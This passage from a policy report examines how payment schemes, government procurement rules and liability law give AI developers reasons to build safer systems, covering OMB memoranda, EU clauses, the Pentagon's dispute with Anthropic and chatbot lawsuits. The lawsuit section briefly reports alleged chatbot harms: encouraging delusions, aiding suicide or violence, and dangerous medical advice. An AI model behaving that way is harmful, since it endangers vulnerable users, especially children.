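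The supporters are right to compare AI with the care people actually get, which for some patients is none. But the comparison should be made separately for groups with a known reason to be at risk, and a limit on severe errors should apply whatever the average result. Otherwise a developer could meet the standard by helping the majority who are easy to help. The standard also needs updating, because a tool that beats the care of 2026 may be worse than the alternatives in 2030.

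### Where payment by results could work

A payer can tie payment to a result only if the result appears soon, depends substantially on the tool, and can be checked by someone other than the developer. Few uses of AI meet all three conditions.

| Use of AI | Possible result to pay for | When it appears | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing blood pressure or diabetes | Blood pressure or average blood sugar | Months | Yes, with a comparison group and checks for overtreatment |
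| Helping people stop smoking | Abstinence confirmed by a test | Months | Yes, if the test is hard to predict and relapse counts |
| Treating pain or depression | The patient's own score | Weeks to months | Partly, since only the patient can report it and many improve without treatment |
| Warning of decline in hospital patients | Deaths or emergency transfers | Days | Only across many hospitals, because staff and treatment also affect the result |
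| General primary care | Overall health | Years | Poorly, because patients have many conditions and treatments |
| Reading scans for cancer | Late-stage cancers and deaths | Years | Poorly |

The last two uses conflict with the roadmap's plans for primary care and screening. PHTI also doubts that payment by results would suit primary care, because outcomes are hard to link to one treatment when patients see several clinicians. For screening, Medicare could pay for cancers that a biopsy confirms within weeks. That would reward developers for finding more cancers, including slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient, but would not penalise them for cancers their software missed.

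## What do governments reward when they buy AI?

Payment by results is rarely practical when a city buys a chatbot for residents or a ministry buys software to sort benefit claims. The buyer must decide what to reward before anyone has used the product, announce its rules, and apply them equally to every bidder. The wording of the tender therefore determines which properties of the product can earn the developer money.

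### Minimum requirement, score or contract term

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer can turn a principle such as human oversight into a rule. The buyer can write it as a mandatory requirement, which every bid must meet; an evaluation criterion, which earns a bid points towards winning the contract; or an acceptance condition, which is a test the product must pass before it goes into use. In the paper's example, a system recommends decisions on individual cases, and the buyer requires that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer could also give points for clear explanations, and refuse delivery until staff have worked through realistic cases with the system.

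Like the pass-or-fail steps before a billing code, a requirement gives developers little reason to exceed the minimum. Requirements also have to be precise. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a system can have an override that staff can't use because the screen is confusing or they have too little time. Points reward improvement beyond the minimum, but only if the panel can tell a better product from a worse one. Contract terms apply after the award, so they can also cover later versions of the product.

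The effect of a contract term depends on how much money it puts at risk. Suppose that making a system more robust adds $200,000 to the developer's costs on a $1 million contract and raises the system's chance of passing a demanding test from 40% to 95%. If the buyer withholds 10% of the price after a failure, the improvement saves the developer $55,000 on average, far less than it costs. The buyer would have to withhold more than 36% to make the improvement worthwhile. If the whole price depends on passing an acceptance test, the improvement is worth $550,000 on average, but the test covers only the version delivered on the day of the test.

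### How 100 points pick a winner

*Guidelines on EMAT* (2020), an official Serbian guide to choosing the "economically most advantageous tender", lists three bases for awarding a contract: price alone, cost alone, or the best ratio of price to quality. Buyers who use the third usually score bids with a points system.

Suppose an agency gives 40 points for price, 40 for accuracy and 20 for safety. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and every other bid gets 40 multiplied by the ratio of the lowest price to its own price. Two firms do equally well on the accuracy benchmark. One has spent more on robustness and bids $1.2 million, while the other bids $1.0 million.

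| | Robust system | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price points (of 40) | 33.3 | 40 |
| Accuracy points (of 40) | 36 | 36 |
| Safety points from paperwork (of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| **Total with paperwork** | **87.3** | **94** |
| Safety points from a test on unusual cases (of 20) | 18 | 9 |
| **Total with the test** | **87.3** | **85** |

If the panel judges safety by reading policies and certificates, the firm that spent more on robustness loses by 6.7 points. Even with perfect paperwork, it would gain only two more safety points and still lose. If the panel instead tests both systems on unusual cases, that firm wins.

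The value of safety to a bidder depends more on the spread between bidders' safety scores than on the official weight of 20%. If panels give every competent bid between 16 and 20 points for safety, the largest lead is four points, which makes up for a price 11% above the lowest. If scores ranged from 0 to 20, the largest lead would make up for a price double the lowest. A panel that avoids low marks because it can't defend them therefore reduces the reward for safety without changing the published weights.

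Another weakness of this price formula is that a bid with no chance of winning can change which of the other firms wins. Suppose the robust system leads its rival by 18 safety points to 13 but loses the two-firm contest by 87.3 points to 89. If a third firm offers a poor product for $600,000, the robust system's price points fall to 20 and its rival's to 24, and the robust system beats its rival by 74 to 73. Scoring each price against a fixed budget would prevent this.

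An agency could instead add the expected cost of errors to each system's price and choose the lowest total. If the cheaper system makes 30 more wrong decisions over the contract and each costs $10,000 to correct, those errors add $300,000 and bring its total to $1.3 million. The robust system would then win without any safety points, but the agency would need a credible estimate of the errors.

### Three US memoranda

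The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the minimum safeguards adopted under both the Biden and Trump administrations to a decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and civil society groups. That continuity matters because developers have less reason to invest in a property the rules favour if the requirement may disappear after the next election.

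Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide suitable human oversight and let people appeal. An agency official can waive a rule that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and small pilots are exempt. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent practice harder.

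Its companion on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), tells agencies to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must let the agency keep testing afterwards. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that resemble real use and that the vendor can't see, which makes it harder for a developer to tune its product to the test. The memorandum encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also recommends financial incentives, but only after an agency has checked that its measures match the results it wants.

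The third, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), requires two properties of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers to favour an ideology. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, such as results from bias tests on pairs of political questions.

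Hidden tests could reward robustness, whereas document requirements mostly reward good documentation. But only M-26-04 spells out a severe penalty. It tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-25-22, which has the better test, leaves the penalty to each contract. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB does tell agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and in any case before extending them. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

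### The EU's model clauses

European public bodies can copy contract terms that a Commission-supported group of public buyers has published. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) follow the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The group also offers a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a buyer can use the clauses to require these standards before the law does.

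The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the clauses are not binding, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. The Oregon State Bar says the high-risk version ensures alignment with all regulatory requirements, but the Commission leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update minor and objects that the commentary does little to explain how to apply the clauses or combine them with the rest of a contract. This is a serious gap for a small authority. A clause that requires "appropriate" robustness has little effect on a developer until someone chooses a test, a pass mark and a penalty.

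| Rule | Properties required | Who tests | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Performance in expected conditions, human oversight and a route of appeal, for high-impact AI | The agency, or the vendor using the agency's data | The agency must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver |
| M-25-22 | Fitness for purpose, privacy and ease of changing supplier | The agency, with hidden data, or the vendor under close supervision | Depends on the contract; OMB encourages a return to the previous version |
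| M-26-04 | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models | Mainly the vendor, through its documents; users report bad answers | A chance to correct the problem, then possible termination |
| EU high-risk clauses | The AI Act's requirements, including accuracy, robustness and oversight | The supplier has to show that its system complies | Depends largely on the wider contract |

### What vendors tell public buyers

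The best evidence on safety paperwork comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local. Its FactSheet has 23 open questions for vendors about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them, nine from vendors and ten from government.

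Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare products. Twenty-two FactSheets received the lowest of three marks on training data. Vendors did much better at explaining what their product was for, with 16 receiving the top mark.

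Some vendors answered the question about performance with a throughput figure; one reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Vendors said they wanted to stand out from competitors, and the coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable list that works like a marketplace. Some buyers encouraged this approach. One official reported caring only about how a product solved the problem, not how it was programmed. The coalition mainly checks whether a vendor has answered every question, not whether the answers are accurate.

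A FactSheet can still give officials a starting point for questions. When a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, an official can ask who reviews what, and how often. One vendor found that sharing more information led to better opportunities with state and local governments. But the sample includes only vendors who chose to deal with the coalition, and a FactSheet is not a formal bid. Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare what vendors wrote with how their products later performed, so the study can't show whether the more open vendors had safer systems.

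Many purchases get even less scrutiny. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. Purchasing rules often exempt anything below a certain price, so staff could get free or cheap AI tools without the usual review. A low price doesn't mean low risk, since a free chatbot can give thousands of residents wrong advice about their benefits. Developers gain from pricing below the limit, because their products can come into daily use before anyone examines them. Employees also said their cities lacked the leverage to demand more from vendors. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have even less bargaining power.

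Federal agencies have more money but some of the same problems. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that agencies were missing chances to share useful contract terms, including testing requirements. FedScoop reports that officials at four of them, including the Defense Department, were not ready to contribute to a shared library because their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. According to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a summary of the audit, the disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't add the testing terms it wanted. k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* adds that early contracts for Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, had no performance measures specific to AI. In both cases the agency put speed ahead of being able to hold a supplier to account, and rules on testing can't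 help an agency if its contract leaves testing out.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that a supplier remove some safeguards, whereas the buyers described so far want suppliers to add them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered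 officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and it refused.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This went much further than ending a contract, because it also barred other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

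The department made the designations under two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and excluding it from contractors' defence work.

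Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

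### GSA's March draft and June revision

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so its standard terms can reach most of the government. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for all contracts for AI capabilities. The draft would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose, extending the Pentagon's position to civilian agencies and leaving suppliers little room to enforce their own limits. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman linked the draft's timing to the Anthropic dispute.

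GSA's draft licence fitted awkwardly with OMB's memo M-26-04, which requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy that separates appropriate from inappropriate uses. OMB treats a supplier's limits as information that a buyer needs, but the draft would have let the buyer override those limits.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revision on June 17 that withdrew the licence. The new clause focuses on protecting government data, and PilieroMazza, another law firm, says it applies only where a language model processes such data. It exempts AI embedded in common commercial products. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also agreed to protect trade secrets and to give a supplier written notice and time to fix a breach before terminating its contract for cause.

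*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that even the narrower clause's duties pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers that have no contract with the government. A software firm that builds a federal help desk on someone else's model would have to get that developer to agree to them. These duties give developers a reason to separate and protect government data, but they don't reward fewer errors on unusual cases.

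Comments closed on August 3, and GSA appears not to have issued a final version by early December. GSA could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or, more quickly, by deviating from its existing rules (Parker Poe, 2026). Existing contractors would then have 60 days to accept it (Ramsden and Loring, 2026).

### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government argues that elected officials should choose military policy, within limits set by legislators and enforced by courts. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, so a supplier's terms of service should not impose a ban that Congress has not passed. The Pentagon also has its own policy on autonomous weapons, and the law already restricts surveillance. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would have to check several companies' policies before acting, and a dispute over what "mass surveillance"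 means could arise in the middle of an operation. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the department's central point as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

This argument is stronger for AI because a supplier can change its product after the sale. Unlike a rifle maker, who can't stop a rifle from firing once it is sold, a developer can train the next version of a model to refuse a task. The court's majority accepted this concern, finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the department considers authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

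The suppliers' case for limiting how their AI is used starts with what they know about the product. A limit on use can be a safety limit, like the maximum load on a crane. If a company knows that its model sometimes misidentifies objects, it has good reason to forbid uses where no person can catch the mistake before someone dies. A seller that writes a ban on fully autonomous weapons into the contract is in effect requiring human oversight.

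Suppliers can also argue that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. Legislators wrote many privacy rules when analysing millions of people's records took too much labour to be practical, and AI removes that obstacle. Government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is legal, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to sue. The department can also change its weapons policy without asking anyone outside government, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract.

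Suppliers also claim a right to decline business without being punished. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A department that dislikes a company's terms can buy from a competitor. If it also excludes the company from other firms' defence work, refusal becomes much more expensive for that company and for any supplier considering similar limits.

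Contract terms can address part of this disagreement. If the department fears a hidden change to the model, it can buy a fixed version, test each update and require its own consent before installation, much as OMB encourages civilian agencies to do in M-25-22, which does not cover national security systems. If the supplier fears unreliable targeting, the contract can lift the limit once the system passes an agreed test. Neither remedy settles the dispute over surveillance, because the supplier may object to that use even if the system works perfectly. The remedies also don't settle whether a refusal justifies excluding the supplier from the supply chain, which is a separate question from whether the department should have to buy on Anthropic's terms.

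### One model for everyone or a special version

In wartime, governments were such important customers for artificial limbs that inventors changed what they worked on. Governments are a much smaller part of the market for general-purpose AI. Brookings found 1,743 federal contracts that mentioned AI for its 2026 analysis, up from 489 for its 2024 analysis. But it also cites a forecast of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026, and Anthropic's $200 million government contract is less than 0.01% of that amount. The forecast covers much more than language models, so this comparison understates the government's importance to a single developer.

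Size is only part of the explanation, because a developer can often meet a public buyer's demands without changing the product it sells to everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $5 billion a year in profit from other customers and would earn $60 million from public contracts if it added a property that public buyers demand. Building the property into its main model would cost $10 million a year, and maintaining a separate government version would cost $30 million.

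| Effect on other customers | Cost of changing the main model | Cost of a separate version | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't mind | $10 million | $30 million | Change the main model |
| 1% of their business leaves | $60 million | $30 million | Separate version |

The developer will change its main model if doing so drives away less than 0.4% of its other business. The value of the public contracts determines whether it responds at all, but its choice between changing the main model and building a separate version depends largely on how other customers react. If exclusion by the Pentagon put another $400 million of business with defence contractors at risk, refusing would cost the developer far more, but a separate version would still cost less than losing 1% of its other customers. Pressure of this kind is therefore more likely to produce a special military version than a change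 to the public one.

A developer has good reason to make its main model more robust, because hospitals, banks and ministries all want fewer errors on unusual cases, and training a second model for one of them would be expensive. It has less reason to remove a limit on weapons or surveillance from the main model, because other customers gain nothing from the change and some may object.

A developer might achieve ideological neutrality by retraining its model, or just by writing different instructions for the government's copy. M-26-04 allows for the second approach, since agencies may request additional information about hidden instructions, content filters and settings that customers can adjust. They may also ask about changes made to satisfy foreign governments, which would make little sense if every country received the same product.

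Small buyers can gain influence by acting together. A $50,000 profit from one city contract would never justify a $10 million change, but 1,000 cities with the same requirement would bring in $50 million. A report from the Federation of American Scientists identified over 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone, so the demand exists. However, shared purchasing agreements can lock many governments into the same terms, as the report warns, so terms that mistakenly reward paperwork would affect every member.

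A special version also creates a safety risk. Fewer people use it, so its rare faults take longer to appear, and tests of the public model may not apply to it. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, a public service that handles ten million requests a day would see it about ten times daily. A department with 10,000 requests a day would first see it after more than three months, on average.

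## Does liability push developers to build safer systems?

A government buying AI has to choose its safety requirements before anyone uses the product. Lawsuits start after someone has been harmed, so they can penalize developers for faults that no buyer thought to ask about. How much this influences developers depends largely on what victims have to prove and whether the developer could afford to pay them.

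### Care and the amount of risky activity

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) considers an injurer who spends *x* on care. An accident causes harm *h* and has probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and *X* is the spending that minimizes it.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm. Its cost is the same as society's, so it spends *X*, the amount that minimizes the total. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require. If they require *X*, an injurer that spends *X* owes nothing and would gain nothing by spending more. Spending less would make it liable and cost at least *X + p(X)h*. Both rules therefore lead to the right amount of care, provided the courts set the negligence standard correctly.

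*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first showed that the two rules have different effects on how often an injurer engages in a risky activity. Under negligence, a careful injurer doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when deciding whether to expand. Suppose proper care costs an AI developer $10,000 per hospital and leaves $15,000 of expected harm, and a new hospital would bring in $18,000 before these costs. The developer would gain $8,000 from the sale under negligence but lose $7,000 under strict liability, so it would sell only under negligence. This difference matters for software because a company can supply it to thousands of additional sites at little cost, including sites where it works badly.

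Users can also prevent accidents, but they would have less financial reason to be careful if developers always compensated victims in full. A defence that reduces payments to careless victims can restore that incentive. However, no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both developers and users to the right level of activity, meaning how much they supply or use a system. Shavell favours strict liability where the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. That condition fits a patient whose X-ray is processed by hospital software better than someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice and could check the answer.

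### Precautions that a court can examine

Courts need less information under strict liability, because they mainly have to establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. They can't include a precaution in the negligence standard if they can't observe it, and Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

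A court can find out whether an AI developer ran a standard test or ignored a fault that its staff had reported, but it is much harder to judge how thoroughly engineers searched for failures that nobody had described. Suppose $300,000 of documented testing would satisfy a court, and another $200,000 of open-ended searching would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the search saves the developer a net $300,000. Under negligence, the documented testing already protects the developer from liability, so the search loses it $200,000. Negligence therefore shares a weakness with bonuses for benchmark accuracy, because it rewards only work that someone else can check.

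Courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They generally also require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects this requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. A popular chatbot would be unlikely to meet it, so people harmed by AI have turned to product liability, a separate body of law under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

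### A developer with too little to lose

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $50 million harm from 5% to 1%. Under full strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected cost from $2.5 million to $1.5 million, so the developer takes it. But a company with assets of $20 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution raises its expected cost from $1.0 million to $1.2 million. The company therefore doesn't take it, although society would gain $1 million if it did.

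*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. They take too little care and start activities they should avoid. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

The problem is smaller under negligence, because taking proper care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. The table applies both rules to the $1 million precaution, on the assumptions that the legal standard requires the precaution and that its cost does not reduce the assets available to victims.

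| Developer's assets | Expected cost without the precaution | With it, strict liability | With it, negligence | Who takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $0.75 million | $1.15 million | $1.0 million | Neither |
| $22 million | $1.10 million | $1.22 million | $1.0 million | Only the developer under negligence |
| $30 million | $1.50 million | $1.30 million | $1.0 million | Both |
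| $50 million or more | $2.50 million | $1.50 million | $1.0 million | Both |

In this example, negligence gives developers with between $20 million and $25 million a reason to take the precaution, while strict liability does not. But if a court could not observe the precaution, negligence would give no developer a reason to take it.

A low chance of being held liable has the same effect as limited assets. If a rich developer pays for only 40% of the harms it causes, its expected cost under strict liability is again $1.0 million without the precaution and $1.2 million with it. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5, which would bring the average payment per harm back to $50 million, but a company with $20 million could not pay the larger award.

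Very large harms could exceed any developer's assets. In one of its model bills on AI liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes strict liability for all catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so plaintiffs would not need to prove a defect. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and alter it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Strict liability would make such cases much easier to win, but a developer worth $100 billion would still treat a trillion-dollar disaster as a $100 billion loss.

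A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude small firms whose activities are worthwhile. For example, a start-up with a useful tool for a rare disease might never reach the market.

### The EU's revised product rules

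The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, cybersecurity and whether the product can keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so, which could help a patient whose tumour the software missed. The release of a better or safer version does not by itself make the old one defective.

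Liability for defects is weaker than the strict liability in Shavell's model, because the developer pays only for missed tumours that result from a defect. If courts decide what safety to expect by looking at similar products, a developer may have little reason to make its product safer than its competitors' products.

The directive is stronger on updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The directive therefore gives a company that can still update the X-ray software it has sold a reason to keep it safe, which a fee per scan does not.

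Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product is defective if the developer fails to comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

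For technically complex products, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link may only need to show that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the example of the $1 million precaution, the presumptions would change a rich developer's decision if they raised its chance of being held liable from 40% to more than 50%.

Disclosure covers only the evidence that the developer has. A company that never tested its tool on images from portable machines has no bad results to disclose. The presumption for complex products reduces the advantage of not testing but may not remove it.

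A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence probably would not cover a fault in one of every 10,000 scans if a larger study could have found it. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

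The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property that the victim uses only for work and any data that the victim uses for work. Someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan generally has no claim under the directive. Victims have three years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims normally expire after ten years, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

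A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing over AI under national negligence rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend on national law, which varies between countries.

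### Is a chatbot a product?

The EU has settled whether software is a product subject to strict liability, but the question is still in dispute in the US. According to lawyer Jamie Lanphear, the majority rule in the US is that electronic data is not a product for this purpose, though a bill would overturn that rule (Lanphear, 2025). Under the rule, someone harmed by software has to prove negligence or rely on another kind of claim.

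The main challenge to this rule came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the company's chatbots. His mother argued that the chatbots' design was defective. The company replied that its app was software, not a physical good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida let the product claim go ahead, and in July it refused to allow an early appeal, the National Law Review reports. The May ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

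According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), the court treated the app as a product only for claims about alleged design defects, not for claims about the ideas a chatbot expresses. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a harmful answer is harder to classify because the developer's training helped shape it. If other courts adopt this distinction, developers will have more reason to improve the features around the model than the answers it gives. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a wider shift from treating AI as a service to treating it as a product, which leads courts to analyse these claims in product-liability terms.

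Developers still contest that shift. In May 2026 Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In consolidated California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Its position, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, is that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

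Even if courts ruled that chatbots are products, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will largely decide negligence and wrongful death claims. A court would have to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

Courts can apply other kinds of law without deciding whether an AI system is a product. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). State governments have mainly used consumer protection law. Eight sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*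 reports a further suit by Texas.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists alleged harms including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide or violence. The states also allege that OpenAI did not test new models enough and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

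The amounts at stake could be large. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety on social media. But a company can reduce its exposure to deception claims either by making the product safer or by promising less. A warning that a chatbot gives unreliable medical advice would make the company's statements more accurate without improving the advice.

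### Bills that would change the rules

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. One of them, the bipartisan AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Its grounds for suing a developer include defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise (Durbin and Hawley, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). A business customer would face the same liability as the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The customer could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

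That last rule would give hospitals a reason to avoid developers with few assets, and would partly solve the problem of injurers who can't pay. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over harms that occurred before it became law. This could compensate more victims, but it can't change developers' past decisions not to take precautions.

Two narrower proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft proposal by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties matter because someone harmed by another person's agent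 did not choose the product and could not have paid more for a safer one.

A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on incentives would depend on whether the federal duty was stricter than the state rules it replaced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses the opposite approach, giving developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity could make companies more open about their failures, but it would also remove the financial reason to take precautions that the auditors don't examine.

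### What happened in other industries

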